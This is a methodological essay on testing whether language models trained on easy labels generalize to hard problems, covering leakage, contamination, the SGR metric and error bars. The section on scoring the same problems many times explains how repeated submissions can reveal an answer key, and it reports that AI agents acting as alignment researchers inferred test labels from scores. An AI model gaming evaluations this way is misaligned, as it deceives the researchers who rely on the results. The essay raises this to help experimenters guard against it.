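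Using a stronger model to write the easy solutions is questionable because it has probably learned from solutions to hard problems, and what it writes may pass on some of that skill. In a real labeling gap, the strongest models would have no stronger model to learn from. Burns and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Before training their models on preference labels, they trained them to predict the chatbot replies in the dataset, including those that people had ranked worst. This step used no preference labels and raised the recovered fraction by roughly 10 to 20 points. But some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so they suggest collecting replies only from weaker models in future.

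Near-duplicates cause a simpler leak. If the easy tier contains a reworded version of a hard problem, the method sees the answer in its training labels. Burns and colleagues trained the weak supervisor on half of each dataset and used it to produce weak labels for the other half. They kept examples that shared a question or a passage in the same half. An experimenter with a graded dataset can search for overlapping text between the tiers and keep matching examples in the same tier.

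#### Assuming that half the answers are right

Many experiments ask the model to judge whether a proposed answer is correct, and researchers usually arrange for half of the proposed answers to be correct. Canavan and colleagues needed the true labels to filter GSM8K so that each question had one correct and one incorrect solution. Burns and colleagues also needed them, because they randomly dropped examples from any dataset in which one class made up more than 55% of the data.

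A balanced test set does no harm if the method doesn't use the balance, but Burns and colleagues' best method for language tasks did. It reinforces the strong model's own confident predictions, and it sets the threshold for "correct" so that exactly half of each batch falls above it. They describe this as building in an assumption about the distribution of labels. The assumption made little difference in most cases but a significant one in a few.

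The assumption helps a model that can rank 100 solutions from most to least plausible but has no cutoff between correct and incorrect ones. If the experimenter knows that exactly 50 are correct, the cutoff goes after the top 50. Pairs in which one solution must be correct provide even more information, because the model only has to rank one solution above the other and never has to detect that both are wrong.

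In a real labeling gap, people would not know what share of a model's hard solutions were correct. They could guess from the easy tier, but the share is likely to be lower on harder problems. Canavan and colleagues therefore give their methods no information about the label distribution during training, and in some experiments they deliberately unbalance the training set. For unbalanced datasets, Burns and colleagues recommend computing the threshold from the weak model's predictions. The corresponding check for an easy-trained method is to vary the share of correct items in the hard tier and see whether the result still holds.

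### Scoring the same problems many times

An experimenter who never opens the answer file can still learn from it, because every score depends on the answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 questions with four options each. Someone who knows no science could submit "A" for every question, note the score, and then change the first answer to "B". If the score rises, the answer is B. If it falls, the answer is A. If it stays the same, the answer is C or D, and one more submission with "C" shows which. Repeating this for every question would reveal the entire answer key in at most 397 submissions.

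Few researchers would do this on purpose, but ordinary development resembles a milder form of it. Researchers change the method, check the hard-tier score and keep the change if the score went up. If 200 answer sheets for a test of 250 true-or-false questions are filled in at random, about half will score above 50%, and those will average about 52.5%. A majority vote among that better half would get about 69% on the same questions and 50% on any new ones. The higher result comes from selecting sheets by their scores, without anyone seeing the answers, even though each score alone reveals very little about them.

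Automation makes the problem worse because a program can request thousands of scores in the time a person takes to request ten. In 2026, AI agents that Anthropic was using as alignment researchers worked out test labels from the scores they received.

The usual protection is to keep some data out of development. Burns and colleagues, for example, tuned the hyperparameters for their language tasks on only eight of the 22 datasets. If a method had merely adapted to those eight, its advantage should have been smaller on the other 14.

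The experimenter can divide the hard problems into a development part and a final part. Scores on the development part still reveal information about its hidden labels, so a method tuned on them has had some hard-tier supervision, and the experimenter should report this. Scores on the final part at least show how much of the improvement was luck. A stricter design allows no hard-tier scores until the method is finished. In both designs, a separate scorer should count the scoring requests and publish the count, because one score from a finished method is much better evidence than the best of 300, even if the two numbers are identical.

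### Answers that the model has already seen

These precautions apply only during the experiment, and the model's earlier training data may already have included the test problems or their answers, which is called *contamination*. Burns and colleagues discuss a broader version, which they call pretraining leakage, and consider it highly likely that GPT-4's training data contained simple science questions similar to those in one of their datasets, at least in some form. Hase and colleagues could not verify that the questions in any of their four datasets were absent from the training data of models such as Llama-2-70B. They concede that some apparent generalization from easy to hard might be recall of memorized answers.

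#### Asking a model to finish the question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, devised a test for whether a model has already seen a problem, which needs no access to the training data. They gave a model only the first part of each problem and let it continue. A model that reproduces the missing words exactly has very probably seen them before, because the first part doesn't reveal how the problem ends.

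One of the problems asks for how many positive integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Wu and colleagues gave two open models of similar size only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question about divisors.

Wu and colleagues ran this test on MATH-500, the 500 problems that Sun and colleagues used for testing. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly, so its MATH-500 results are hard to explain as skill at guessing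 how mathematics problems end.

Llama's rate of exact completions rose to 17.8% when it saw 80% of each MATH-500 problem, probably because the last few words are often predictable. Showing the model less of each problem gives a cleaner result, and testing it on new problems shows how often it succeeds by chance.

The test can show contamination but cannot rule it out, because a model may have learned a problem from a reworded copy or memorized the answer but not the wording. Wu and colleagues report a single rate for all of MATH-500. An experimenter with a hidden tier should calculate the rate separately for the easy and hard problems, because the experiment's result depends mainly on whether the hard ones are contaminated.

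#### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Another warning sign is that a model improves when its training signal contains no information. In reinforcement learning on math problems, a model normally gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi report a case where random rewards improved accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, almost three-quarters of the 29.1-point improvement from true rewards.

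Wu and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one version, a coin flip decided each reward. In another, the model was rewarded for matching a wrong answer it had often given. Both versions noticeably raised the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500, while the Llama model gained little or got worse.

They then wrote a program, RandomCalculation, to generate problems that no model could have memorized. The problems are arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained on 700 problems and tested on 300, separately for 5-step and 10-step expressions. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers while penalizing right ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

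Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped the model retrieve memorized answers. They propose that this happens because of how the training algorithm limits each update. The algorithm stops reinforcing a change once the probability of a word (or, strictly, a piece of a word) has moved by more than a set proportion, 20% in their example. A word with a probability of 0.85 can't hit the upper limit, because its probability would have to reach 1.02. The lower limit still applies, so random rewards raise the word's probability on balance. A word with a probability of 0.5 can hit both limits, so the upward and downward pushes cancel out. Random rewards therefore strengthen outputs the model already gives a high probability, which on a contaminated test often include the memorized solution.

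The completion test is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500, but the evidence that memorization explains the gains from random rewards is weaker. Novelty is not the only difference between RandomCalculation and MATH-500, since RandomCalculation contains only arithmetic and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. Random rewards might bring out habits that help a model with competition problems but not with long calculations. Wu and colleagues also found that the Qwen base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat template, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy it had without the template.

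Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations and treat the question as open. They also describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B, trained with a different algorithm, could not learn when the rewards for half of the questions were reversed. Random rewards evidently do not help every Qwen model under every training procedure.

The warning applies whatever the cause. If random rewards can add 21 points on MATH-500, training on labels from levels 1–3 might add a similar amount without teaching the model anything about levels 4 and 5.

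#### How contamination changes the comparison

Contamination can affect the floor, the easy-trained score or both, depending on when the model reproduces memorized answers. Suppose that on a hard tier of 100 problems, an uncontaminated model would score 40 with no labels, 45 after easy training and 50 after hard training, but the model being tested has memorized the answers to 20 of the problems that all three versions would otherwise get wrong.

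| When the model recalls the 20 answers | Floor | Easy-trained | Ceiling | Supervision Gap Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 45 | 50 | 50% |
| Always | 60 | 65 | 70 | 50% |
| Only after training | 40 | 65 | 70 | 83% |
| Only before training | 60 | 45 | 50 | 150%, although training lowered the score |

If the model always recalls the answers, the fraction stays the same, but every score is 20 points too high and the model looks far more capable than it is. Recall that appears only after training is more misleading. The untrained model may have memorized an answer but fail to give it in the required form until a few easy examples teach it that form. The score on the hard tier then jumps after training on easy labels, which is the result the experiment was designed to detect.

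The case in the last row is less likely but possible. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If so, it would inflate a zero-shot floor more than a fine-tuned score. Their chess experiments show that the floor can be high when a model has already seen relevant data. The models had seen many games by players rated 1800 or higher, and some solved more puzzles with no further training than after training on a much weaker model's labels.

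Training another copy of the model on the same easy problems with random answers helps detect recall that appears only after training. If this copy's hard-tier score rises almost as much as the properly trained copy's, the easy labels contributed little beyond the format. Canavan and colleagues include a similar baseline, a prompt whose examples have random labels. Hase and colleagues tried prompts with trivially simple questions in the right format and found that accuracy still depended on how hard the example questions were. This is evidence that their models learned more than the format, although it does not rule out memorized answers. Wu and colleagues also recommend testing several families of models, because Llama's results exposed the problem with Qwen's.

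#### What new and private problems repair

Hase and colleagues recommend test sets that are private or that postdate the model's training data. The AIME, a math contest, illustrates the benefit of newer problems. The contest hardly changed from 2024 to 2025, but the 2025 problems appeared after Qwen2.5-Math-7B was released. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model exactly reproduced the rest of 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 problems.

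New problems rule out memorized answers, at least until the next generation of models trains on them, but they tend to be scarce. Each year's AIME set has 30 problems, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points in either direction. LiveMathBench has 100 problems, which reduces the margin to about 10 points. Generated problems, such as those in RandomCalculation, solve the shortage, and their difficulty can be scaled by the number of steps. But a computer can answer all of them instantly, so they represent only a narrow part of what people find hard to label.

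A private set can stay uncontaminated for longer, and its owner can limit how many scores each team receives. Neither kind of set fully removes what Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage, because a new problem may need only a trick that people apply to hundreds of similar problems in the pretraining data. In a real labeling gap, the model might have no such human examples to learn from.

Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this with DINO image models, which learn from pictures without labels. They used AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label training images for a small classifier on top of the larger DINO model. The small classifier reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained on the true labels. A model can therefore do better than its supervisor even when its pretraining included no human answers to the task. However, this was a weak-to-strong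 experiment and did not divide the images by difficulty.

### What an experimenter would know in a real labeling gap

In most of these leaks, people use the hidden answers to decide something they would otherwise have to guess. The table compares the information they would have if the labels were really missing with the more convenient information available in a simulation.

| Decision | Available in a real labeling gap | Tempting in the simulation |
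|---|---|---|
| When to stop training | Accuracy on held-out easy problems, or a length fixed in advance | The point where hard-tier accuracy peaks |
| Which prompt, layer or hyperparameters to use | Results on the easy tier | Whatever scores best on the hard tier |
| Which end of a probe's scale means "true" | Labeled easy statements | The sign with the higher hard-tier AUROC |
| Which solutions to train on | Easy solutions that people have checked, and unchecked attempts at hard problems | Hard solutions that match the recorded answer or pass the hidden tests |
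| Who writes the example solutions | People, or models no stronger than the one in training | A stronger model that has learned from hard solutions |
| What share of hard items is correct | A rough guess | Exactly half |
| Which changes to the method to keep | Easy-tier results and arguments about why a change should help | A new hard-tier score after every change |
| Which hard problems to use | Problems whose answers nobody has published | A well-known dataset with its solutions online |

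## Comparing the easy-trained method with a floor and a ceiling

If no hidden answer has reached the method, the experiment ends with three accuracies on the same hard problems: the floor, the easy-trained score and the ceiling. Hase and colleagues combine them into the Supervision Gap Recovered:

SGR = (easy-trained score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 40%, a ceiling of 50% and an easy-trained score of 48%, easy labels raised the model's score by 8 points and hard labels raised it by 10, so the SGR is 8/10, or 80%. The SGR is 0% at the floor and 100% at the ceiling, but it can fall outside this range. An easy-trained score of 52% would give 120%, and a score of 38% would give −20%.

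### How the choice of baseline changes the verdict

Weak-to-strong experiments use a similar ratio. Burns and colleagues call it the performance gap recovered (PGR), and later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adopts the same formula:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

PGR and SGR have different starting points, so they can lead to opposite conclusions. On college-level MMLU questions, Hase and colleagues got 35.4% from Llama-2-7b with college-level examples in its prompt. The larger Llama-2-70b scored 48.3% with no examples and 53.6% with college-level ones. If the small model were the supervisor, then before learning anything from it, the large model would have an SGR of 0% but a PGR of (48.3 − 35.4) / (53.6 − 35.4) = 71%.

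Hase and colleagues chose their baseline for this reason. The PGR still makes sense when the worry is that a student will copy its teacher's mistakes, because it shows how far the student surpasses the teacher. An easy-trained method has no weak teacher, so the useful comparison is with the same model without labels. Burns and colleagues recognize the problem too, suggesting that some of their high PGRs may arise because the strong model's knowledge is easy to bring out. In a test on seven language tasks, their largest models did about as well on many of them with five correctly labeled examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning.

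A zero-shot floor can also be misleadingly low. Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% of GSM8K's word problems with no examples and 56.2% with eight worked examples. Eight examples are unlikely to have taught it that much arithmetic. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) interprets a similarly poor zero-shot score as a sign that the strong model had not yet realized its capabilities.

A floor that is too low makes the easy labels look more useful than they are. On GSM8K's hard tier, Llama-2-70b scored 23.7% with easy examples and 28.2% with hard ones. Hase and colleagues report an SGR of about 80%, which implies a floor of roughly 6%. If a better zero-shot prompt had raised the floor to 18%, the SGR would have dropped to 56%, even though neither trained score changed. The experimenter should therefore try several unlabeled prompts for the floor and choose between them by their scores on the easy tier.

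### Easy and hard labels on four datasets

The main experiments of Hase and colleagues used Llama-2-70b and four sets of questions: ARC's school science, StrategyQA's yes-or-no trivia, GSM8K's word problems, and the high school and college questions from five science and mathematics subjects in MMLU, which they call MMLU-STEM-5. They compared three ways of learning from labels:

- *In-context learning* puts solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompts held ten examples for ARC and MMLU and up to eight for the other two datasets.
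- A *linear probe* reads the model's activations for each answer option and learns a weighted sum that should be highest for the correct one.
- *QLoRA* stores the model in a compressed form, keeps its original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

Probes and QLoRA each used 160 training examples. The team ran every experiment with five random seeds, each of which selected different training examples and left the remaining questions for testing. For StrategyQA and GSM8K, the examples usually included written reasoning as well as an answer.

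The table gives the results for in-context learning. The last column shows the SGR with its 95% margin of error.

| Hard tier | Questions | Easy examples | Hard examples | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, grade 8 | 1,588 | 89.7% | 89.9% | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU, college | 603 | 53.5% | 53.6% | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA, 4–5 reasoning steps | 427 | 66.2% | 68.3% | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8K, 6–11 steps | 333 | 23.7% | 28.2% | 79% ± 60 |

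Grading ARC by expert rating instead gave an SGR of 98% ± 36, and grading it by cognitive skill gave 100% ± 20. Hase and colleagues report that the SGR is usually between 70% and 100%. Results from the other training methods varied more, from 50% for QLoRA on GSM8K and 61% for probes on StrategyQA to more than 100% in some ARC comparisons. Even training on third-grade science questions improved performance on the college tier, though less than training on high school questions did.

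GSM8K was the weakest case. Easy examples worked better than hard ones on easy problems (68.3% against 62.3%) but worse on hard problems. Hase and colleagues point out that the two kinds of examples did equally well across all difficulties (45.8% and 45.4%), but this does not help people facing a labeling gap, because they care about the hard problems.

These results are from 2023 models. Llama-2-70b is a base model, trained to continue text but not specifically to follow instructions, so a few examples could help a lot by showing it what to produce. Current models usually understand the task from the question alone, so their floors are probably closer to their ceilings, and either kind of label would add less.

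### What the examples taught the model

A high SGR has at least three possible explanations. The model may have learned a skill from easy problems and extended it to hard ones, or it may already have had the skill and needed only a prompt to use it. Researchers call the second process *elicitation*. Or the examples may only have shown the model how to format its answers.

Hase and colleagues tested the last possibility with trivial examples. The questions included which item is usually yellow (cheese, an apple, a carrot or bread) and what people use to wash dishes. They have the same format as MMLU questions but contain no science. The next table shows accuracy on the hard tiers of MMLU and StrategyQA for Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-8x7B, another open model, this time without written reasoning.

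| Model and hard tier | No examples | Trivial | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b, MMLU | 48.8% | 52.7% | 54.0% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, MMLU | 48.6% | 53.0% | 56.6% | 55.9% |
| Llama-2-70b, StrategyQA | 60.9% | 65.3% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, StrategyQA | 57.8% | 63.8% | 66.9% | 65.6% |

Hase and colleagues conclude that format alone does not explain their results, because in three of the four rows the best kind of example beat the others by a statistically significant margin. This seems right, but trivial examples still produced between 55% and 75% of the improvement that easy examples did. On MMLU, Llama-2-70b would reach an SGR of 81% with only the questions about cheese and dishes. A method can therefore reach an SGR of 80% without any relevant supervision, and an experimenter needs to add the trivial prompt as a fourth score to notice this.

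Trivial questions have correct answers, so besides conveying a format, they may prompt the model to answer correctly, where a base model might otherwise continue the text in some other plausible way. Hase and colleagues similarly hypothesize that easy examples draw out existing knowledge, and they do not conclude that the examples teach entirely new skills. One mechanism they suggest is that the model represents whether a statement is true in much the same way across subjects and difficulty levels. Easy examples might then lead it to answer according to that representation.

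The small amount of training is evidence for elicitation, since ten questions cannot cover much high school science and QLoRA made only about 12 updates to its added weights. One question from the paper asks for the minimum time needed to run six program statements on parallel processors, which is 3 units. With no examples, Llama-2-70b gave "1" the highest probability, 32.3%, and "3" only 22.2%. After four high school computer science questions, "3" was ahead with 27.1%, just above "2" with 26.7%. This counts as a change from wrong to right when measuring accuracy, but the model was still close to guessing, so the shift is little evidence of a newly learned skill.

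The SGR is calculated only from final scores, so it cannot distinguish elicitation from the transfer of a skill. The ceiling may also reflect mostly elicitation, since ten college questions probably don't teach a model much college physics. An SGR near 100% may therefore mean only that easy and hard examples elicit the model's existing knowledge equally well. That would still be useful to people who cannot label hard problems if the model already has the knowledge they need, but it gives little reason to expect success where the model would have to learn something new.

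A model may also have seen the test data before. On StrategyQA, the open model Qwen-72B rose from 55.7% to 85.1% with easy examples and to 84.9% with hard ones, an SGR of about 101%. Hase and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier training included StrategyQA questions with written reasoning.

### How much of the difference is chance

With a floor of 48%, a ceiling of 50% and an easy-trained score of 49%, the SGR is 50%. On a test of 443 questions, like the MMLU one for probes and QLoRA, 1 percentage point is about four questions. Four or five more correct answers from the easy-trained version would therefore have raised the SGR to about 100%, and four or five fewer would have lowered it to about 0%.

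The standard error shows how much an accuracy would typically vary if the experimenter drew a different set of similar questions. For an accuracy p on n questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 443, the standard error is 2.4 points, about half the 95% margin of error. In this example, the gap between the floor and the ceiling is smaller than the standard error of either score.

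#### Comparing answers question by question

Comparing two separate accuracies overstates the uncertainty in their difference, because both versions of the model answer the same questions. Miller recommends a *paired comparison*, which takes the difference between the two versions on each question and then averages these differences. The difference is zero on questions that both versions get right or both get wrong. A lucky draw of easy questions raises both scores, so its effect on the difference mostly cancels out.

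Suppose the untrained version answers 213 of the 443 questions correctly and the easy-trained version answers 217. On 44 of the questions, only one version is right: the trained version on 24 and the untrained version on 20. The standard error of the difference is then roughly the square root of 44 divided by 443, or 1.5 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 3.4 points. The improvement is 0.9 points with a 95% interval from about −2 to +4, so even with the smaller standard error, we can't tell whether the easy labels helped.

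Experimenters can estimate in advance how many questions they need. In Miller's example, a test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. Under the same assumptions, 443 questions are enough to detect a difference of about 4.4 points, and detecting 1 point would take roughly 8,700. The 5.3-point gap between floor and ceiling that Hase and colleagues found on MMLU is therefore just large enough to detect, but the 1-point difference between an SGR of 80% and one of 100% is far too small.

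Asking the model each question several times and averaging its scores also helps if its answers vary. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, the same size as GPQA Diamond, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. If the model answers multiple-choice questions without writing out its reasoning, the experimenter can eliminate this noise by using the probability the model assigns to the correct option as its score.

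#### An interval for the ratio

The SGR divides one uncertain difference by another, and the floor appears in both, so the simple formula no longer applies. Hase and colleagues instead used a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results. They arranged each version's results in a grid with a row for every test question and a column for every training run. They then drew rows and columns at random, with repeats allowed, and calculated the SGR from the resampled grids, repeating this 100,000 times. Each time, they used the same questions for all three versions to keep the comparison paired, but drew the training runs separately for each version.

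Drawing columns as well as rows matters because a different choice of training examples can change the score. Extra runs do not replace extra questions, however. Treating five runs on the same 443 questions as 2,215 independent observations makes the interval too narrow. Reworded copies of a question are not independent either, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

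Hase and colleagues' intervals give much weaker support than their headline range suggests. On MMLU, the SGR is 97%, but its interval runs from 38% to 156%. On StrategyQA, the interval runs from −21% to 165%, and the p-value of 0.08 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper describes the results as statistically significant. The p-values test only whether the SGR differs from zero, so a low one is evidence that easy labels helped, but not that they recovered at least 70% of the gap. Only two of the six intervals for in-context learning lie entirely above 70%, and both are for ARC.

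The six estimates are somewhat stronger evidence together, since all are above 70%. But three of them use ARC questions, so the six are not independent. An experimenter who tries several datasets, difficulty measures and training methods will also get some high ratios by luck. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this by adjusting its p-values to account for every comparison between models.

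### When the ratio misleads

Even without sampling error, one ratio cannot replace the three scores behind it. A small gap between floor and ceiling exaggerates trivial differences. Hase and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama-2 on college MMLU questions and describe the SGR as near 100% for all of them:

| Model | Floor | Easy-trained | Ceiling | SGR from these scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 31.2% | 35.8% | 35.4% | 110% |
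| Llama-2-13b | 38.0% | 39.2% | 39.6% | 75% |
| Llama-2-70b | 48.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% | 98% |

For the two smaller models, the easy-trained score is within 0.4 points of the ceiling, so easy and hard examples were almost equally useful to both. Their SGRs are quite different, though, because the 13b model's gap is only 1.6 points. A more extreme case is Llama-2-70b on StrategyQA without written reasoning, where hard examples raised the score by 0.1 points and easy examples raised it by 6.6, for an SGR of 6,600%.

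The ratio can also make a failure look like a success. If the floor is 50%, the easy-trained score 48% and the ceiling 49%, both kinds of training lowered the score, but the SGR is (−2) / (−1), or 200%. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* found scores below the floor, with training at one level of difficulty sometimes leaving a model worse than zero-shot at another. It reports the change in percentage points, so a loss appears as a negative number. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the PGR as invalid when the weak model beats the ceiling, as happened in one comparison on a dataset of ethical judgments, where the weak model scored 89.4% and the ceiling was 86.5%.

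#### A ceiling that is too low

The ceiling depends on how many hard labels the experimenter uses, how accurate they are and how well the training method works, so the SGR can change even when the easy-trained model stays the same. In the opening example, an easy-trained score of 48% with a ceiling of 50% gave an SGR of 80%. If more hard labels had raised the ceiling to 56%, the SGR would have been 50%. If errors in the hard labels had lowered the ceiling to 48%, the SGR would have been 100%.

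The ceilings that Hase and colleagues measured were probably well below the best that Llama-2-70b could do. When they trained it on MMLU questions of mixed difficulty and tested it on all difficulties, QLoRA reached 52.8% with 160 examples and a linear probe reached 53.0%, while putting just ten examples in the prompt gave 56.8%. A high SGR for QLoRA or a probe may therefore mean that the easy-trained version came close to a low ceiling.

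A weak ceiling is sometimes realistic, because hard labels are expensive and unreliable. Hase and colleagues examined this with linear probes. In one experiment, they assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, so 20 hard labels cost the same as 40 easy ones. At equal cost, easy labels gave better accuracy on hard questions more often than not. In another experiment, on MMLU, they assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often. Easy labels gave better results once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

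The error rates are plausible, given how often experts miss questions on MMLU and GPQA. The cost ratio has less support. Hase and colleagues note that it matches the ratio of high school to college questions in their MMLU data, but the number of questions in a dataset is weak evidence of the price of labeling one. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a short summary for general readers, Hase (2024) argues that some hard data can easily cost twice as much and be twice as noisy.

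Both experiments address a milder problem than a labeling gap, because hard labels are still available for a price. They can help someone decide which labels to buy. To judge an easy-trained method, the experimenter should use the cleanest available hard labels for the ceiling and run any noisy version as a separate comparison.

#### Scores above the ceiling

Sun and colleagues report accuracy rather than the SGR or the PGR because their easy-trained models sometimes beat models trained on every level, especially after reinforcement learning. On MATH, their best 7-billion-parameter model with human supervision only on levels 1–3 solved 34.0% of all test problems and 16.0% of those at levels 4–5. Ordinary fine-tuning on all five levels gave 31.4% and 13.7%.

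This comparison changes the training method as well as the labels. Reinforcement learning might work better than fine-tuning, so the result does not show that easy labels are better than a full set. The difference on the hard tier is also only about six problems out of roughly 260, which could easily be due to chance. Fine-tuning on every level is still a useful reference point, but a ceiling for the SGR should differ from the easy-trained version only in its labels.

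Reporting the distance to the ceiling in percentage points avoids many of these problems. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) does this for reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels. On the type of data used for training, its best method, ANCHOR, was on average 0.11 points above a model trained on correct labels. On other types of data, it was 5.45 points below one trained on correct labels for those data.

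The study attributes only 0.23 points of that 5.45-point gap to the weak labels. The remaining 5.22 came from training on one type of data and testing on another, which lowers accuracy even when every label is correct. An easy-trained method faces this second kind of loss, because its labels are correct but its training problems differ from the test problems. The loss may be quite different in size when the problems differ in difficulty rather than in type.

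### What to report

The three hard-tier accuracies should come first, with the number of test questions and training labels. Readers can calculate the SGR from the accuracies, but not the reverse. The accuracy from a prompt with trivial examples should appear beside the floor, to show how much of the improvement came from learning the format.

The most informative comparisons are two paired differences, each with a 95% interval: the easy-trained score minus the floor, and the ceiling minus the easy-trained score. The first shows whether easy labels helped, and the second shows how much lower the score was without the hard labels. If the second interval is wide, a small difference is not evidence that easy labels were as good as hard ones. The experimenter should decide in advance how large a shortfall would matter, then check whether the interval excludes a shortfall of that size.

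The SGR is worth adding when the ceiling is clearly above the floor, meaning the interval for that difference excludes zero by a comfortable margin. The SGR also needs its own bootstrap interval. When SGRs are averaged across datasets, one dataset with a tiny gap between floor and ceiling can dominate the result, so averaging the differences in points is safer. If the gap is too small for a meaningful ratio, the experimenter can report the accuracies alone and look for a harder tier or a larger test.

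## Letting the method use hard questions without their answers

A method trained on easy problems never learns from the answers to hard ones, but it may still see the hard questions. The experimenter can hide the whole hard tier until the final test, as Hase and colleagues did, or hide only the answers and let the model practice on the questions, as Sun and colleagues did with levels 4 and 5 of MATH.

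Whether the method should see the hard questions without their answers depends on which real situation the test should imitate. A test about future problems should hide the questions too, because nobody can train on problems that haven't been posed yet. If the test is about known open problems, the method can use the questions, since a laboratory with a list of them can let a model attempt each one thousands of times, even if nobody can mark the attempts.

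The two situations also call for different test questions. With open problems, people want answers to the questions the model practiced on, so it is fair to score those. The scored questions have to be new to the method if they stand in for future problems. Sun and colleagues mixed the two designs by letting their model practice on hard questions from 11,500 training problems but scoring it on a separate 500. Their reinforcement learning results therefore measure whether practice on unanswered questions builds a skill that carries over to other hard questions.

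### Reward models trained on easy solutions

Sun and colleagues used Llemma, an open mathematics model with 7-billion- and 34-billion-parameter versions (7b and 34b), both weak by current standards. They trained the generator (the model that writes solutions) and the reward models only on levels 1–3.

An *outcome reward model* learns from labels on whole solutions. The generator wrote 32 solutions to each easy problem, a program checked the final answers, and the reward model learned to predict the results of those checks. A *process reward model* learns from a label on every step. A combined model learned from both kinds of label. On an equal mix of right and wrong solutions to the test problems, the combined 7B model classified 74.4% correctly, compared with 71.7% for the outcome model and 63.5% for the process model. Guessing would give 50%, so none of the models graded solutions reliably.

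An unreliable reward model can still help when it scores many solutions to the same problem. The reward model scored each step from 0 to 1, and a solution's score was the product of its step scores. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the product is 0.08. *Weighted voting* then adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer and submits the answer with the highest total.

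One level 5 problem concerns a robot that takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer and 90 seconds to cross a hallway. The generator mixed up hours and seconds in 139 of its solutions and answered 36 meters, while 99 solutions gave the correct answer of 10 meters. A simple majority vote would select 36. The reward model's scores added up to 11.3 for 36 and 23.7 for 10, so weighted voting selected 10.

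Voting brought most of the improvement over a single attempt. After fine-tuning on easy solutions from GPT-4, the 34b model scored 24.8% with a single attempt, 46.0% with a majority vote over 256 solutions per problem, and 52.5% with a reward model and 1,024 solutions. A fair baseline for a reward model is therefore a majority vote over the same number of solutions. Sun and colleagues plotted that comparison as curves, and weighted voting had a larger advantage on levels 4–5 than on the easy levels. A 7b reward model could also improve the 34b generator. The reward models helped least with counting and probability.

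#### The same test on programming problems

A second experiment used APPS, a set of programming problems with three grades of difficulty. Sun and colleagues trained Code Llama generators and outcome reward models on the introductory problems only, then tested them on 100 introductory problems and 400 harder ones from job interviews and competitions. The 34b generator fully solved 19 of the 400 in one attempt. When the reward model chose among 16 attempts, the number rose to 35.

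The reward model solved 35 hard problems. A perfect one would have solved 63, the number with at least one correct program among the 16, and a random choice would have solved about 18. The reward model therefore closed 38% of the gap between random and perfect choice, a little less than the 44% it closed on the introductory problems. For the 7b models, the figures are 45% on the hard problems and 29% on the easy ones. The counts are small, but they show no sign that the reward models stopped working outside the easy tier.

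### Reinforcement learning on unanswered questions

Choosing among finished solutions does not change the generator. Sun and colleagues also used the reward model to train the generator, in two main ways. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the generator writes solutions and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In iterative direct preference optimization (DPO), the generator writes eight solutions per question, learns to prefer the better of two of them, then repeats the process. For hard questions, the reward came only from the process reward model trained on easy problems.

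Their percentages fit a test set of 238 easy and 262 hard problems, so they can be converted into counts. The table covers the 7b model that started from ChatGPT's solutions to easy problems.

| Training | Easy solved (of 238) | Hard solved (of 262) | Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy solutions | 105 | 39 | 14.9% |
| Then PPO on easy questions, answer checks only | 121 | 40 | 15.3% |
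| Then PPO on all questions, with the reward model | 128 | 42 | 16.0% |
| Then DPO on easy questions, with the reward model | 128 | 42 | 16.0% |
| Then DPO on all questions, with the reward model | 118 | 28 | 10.7% |

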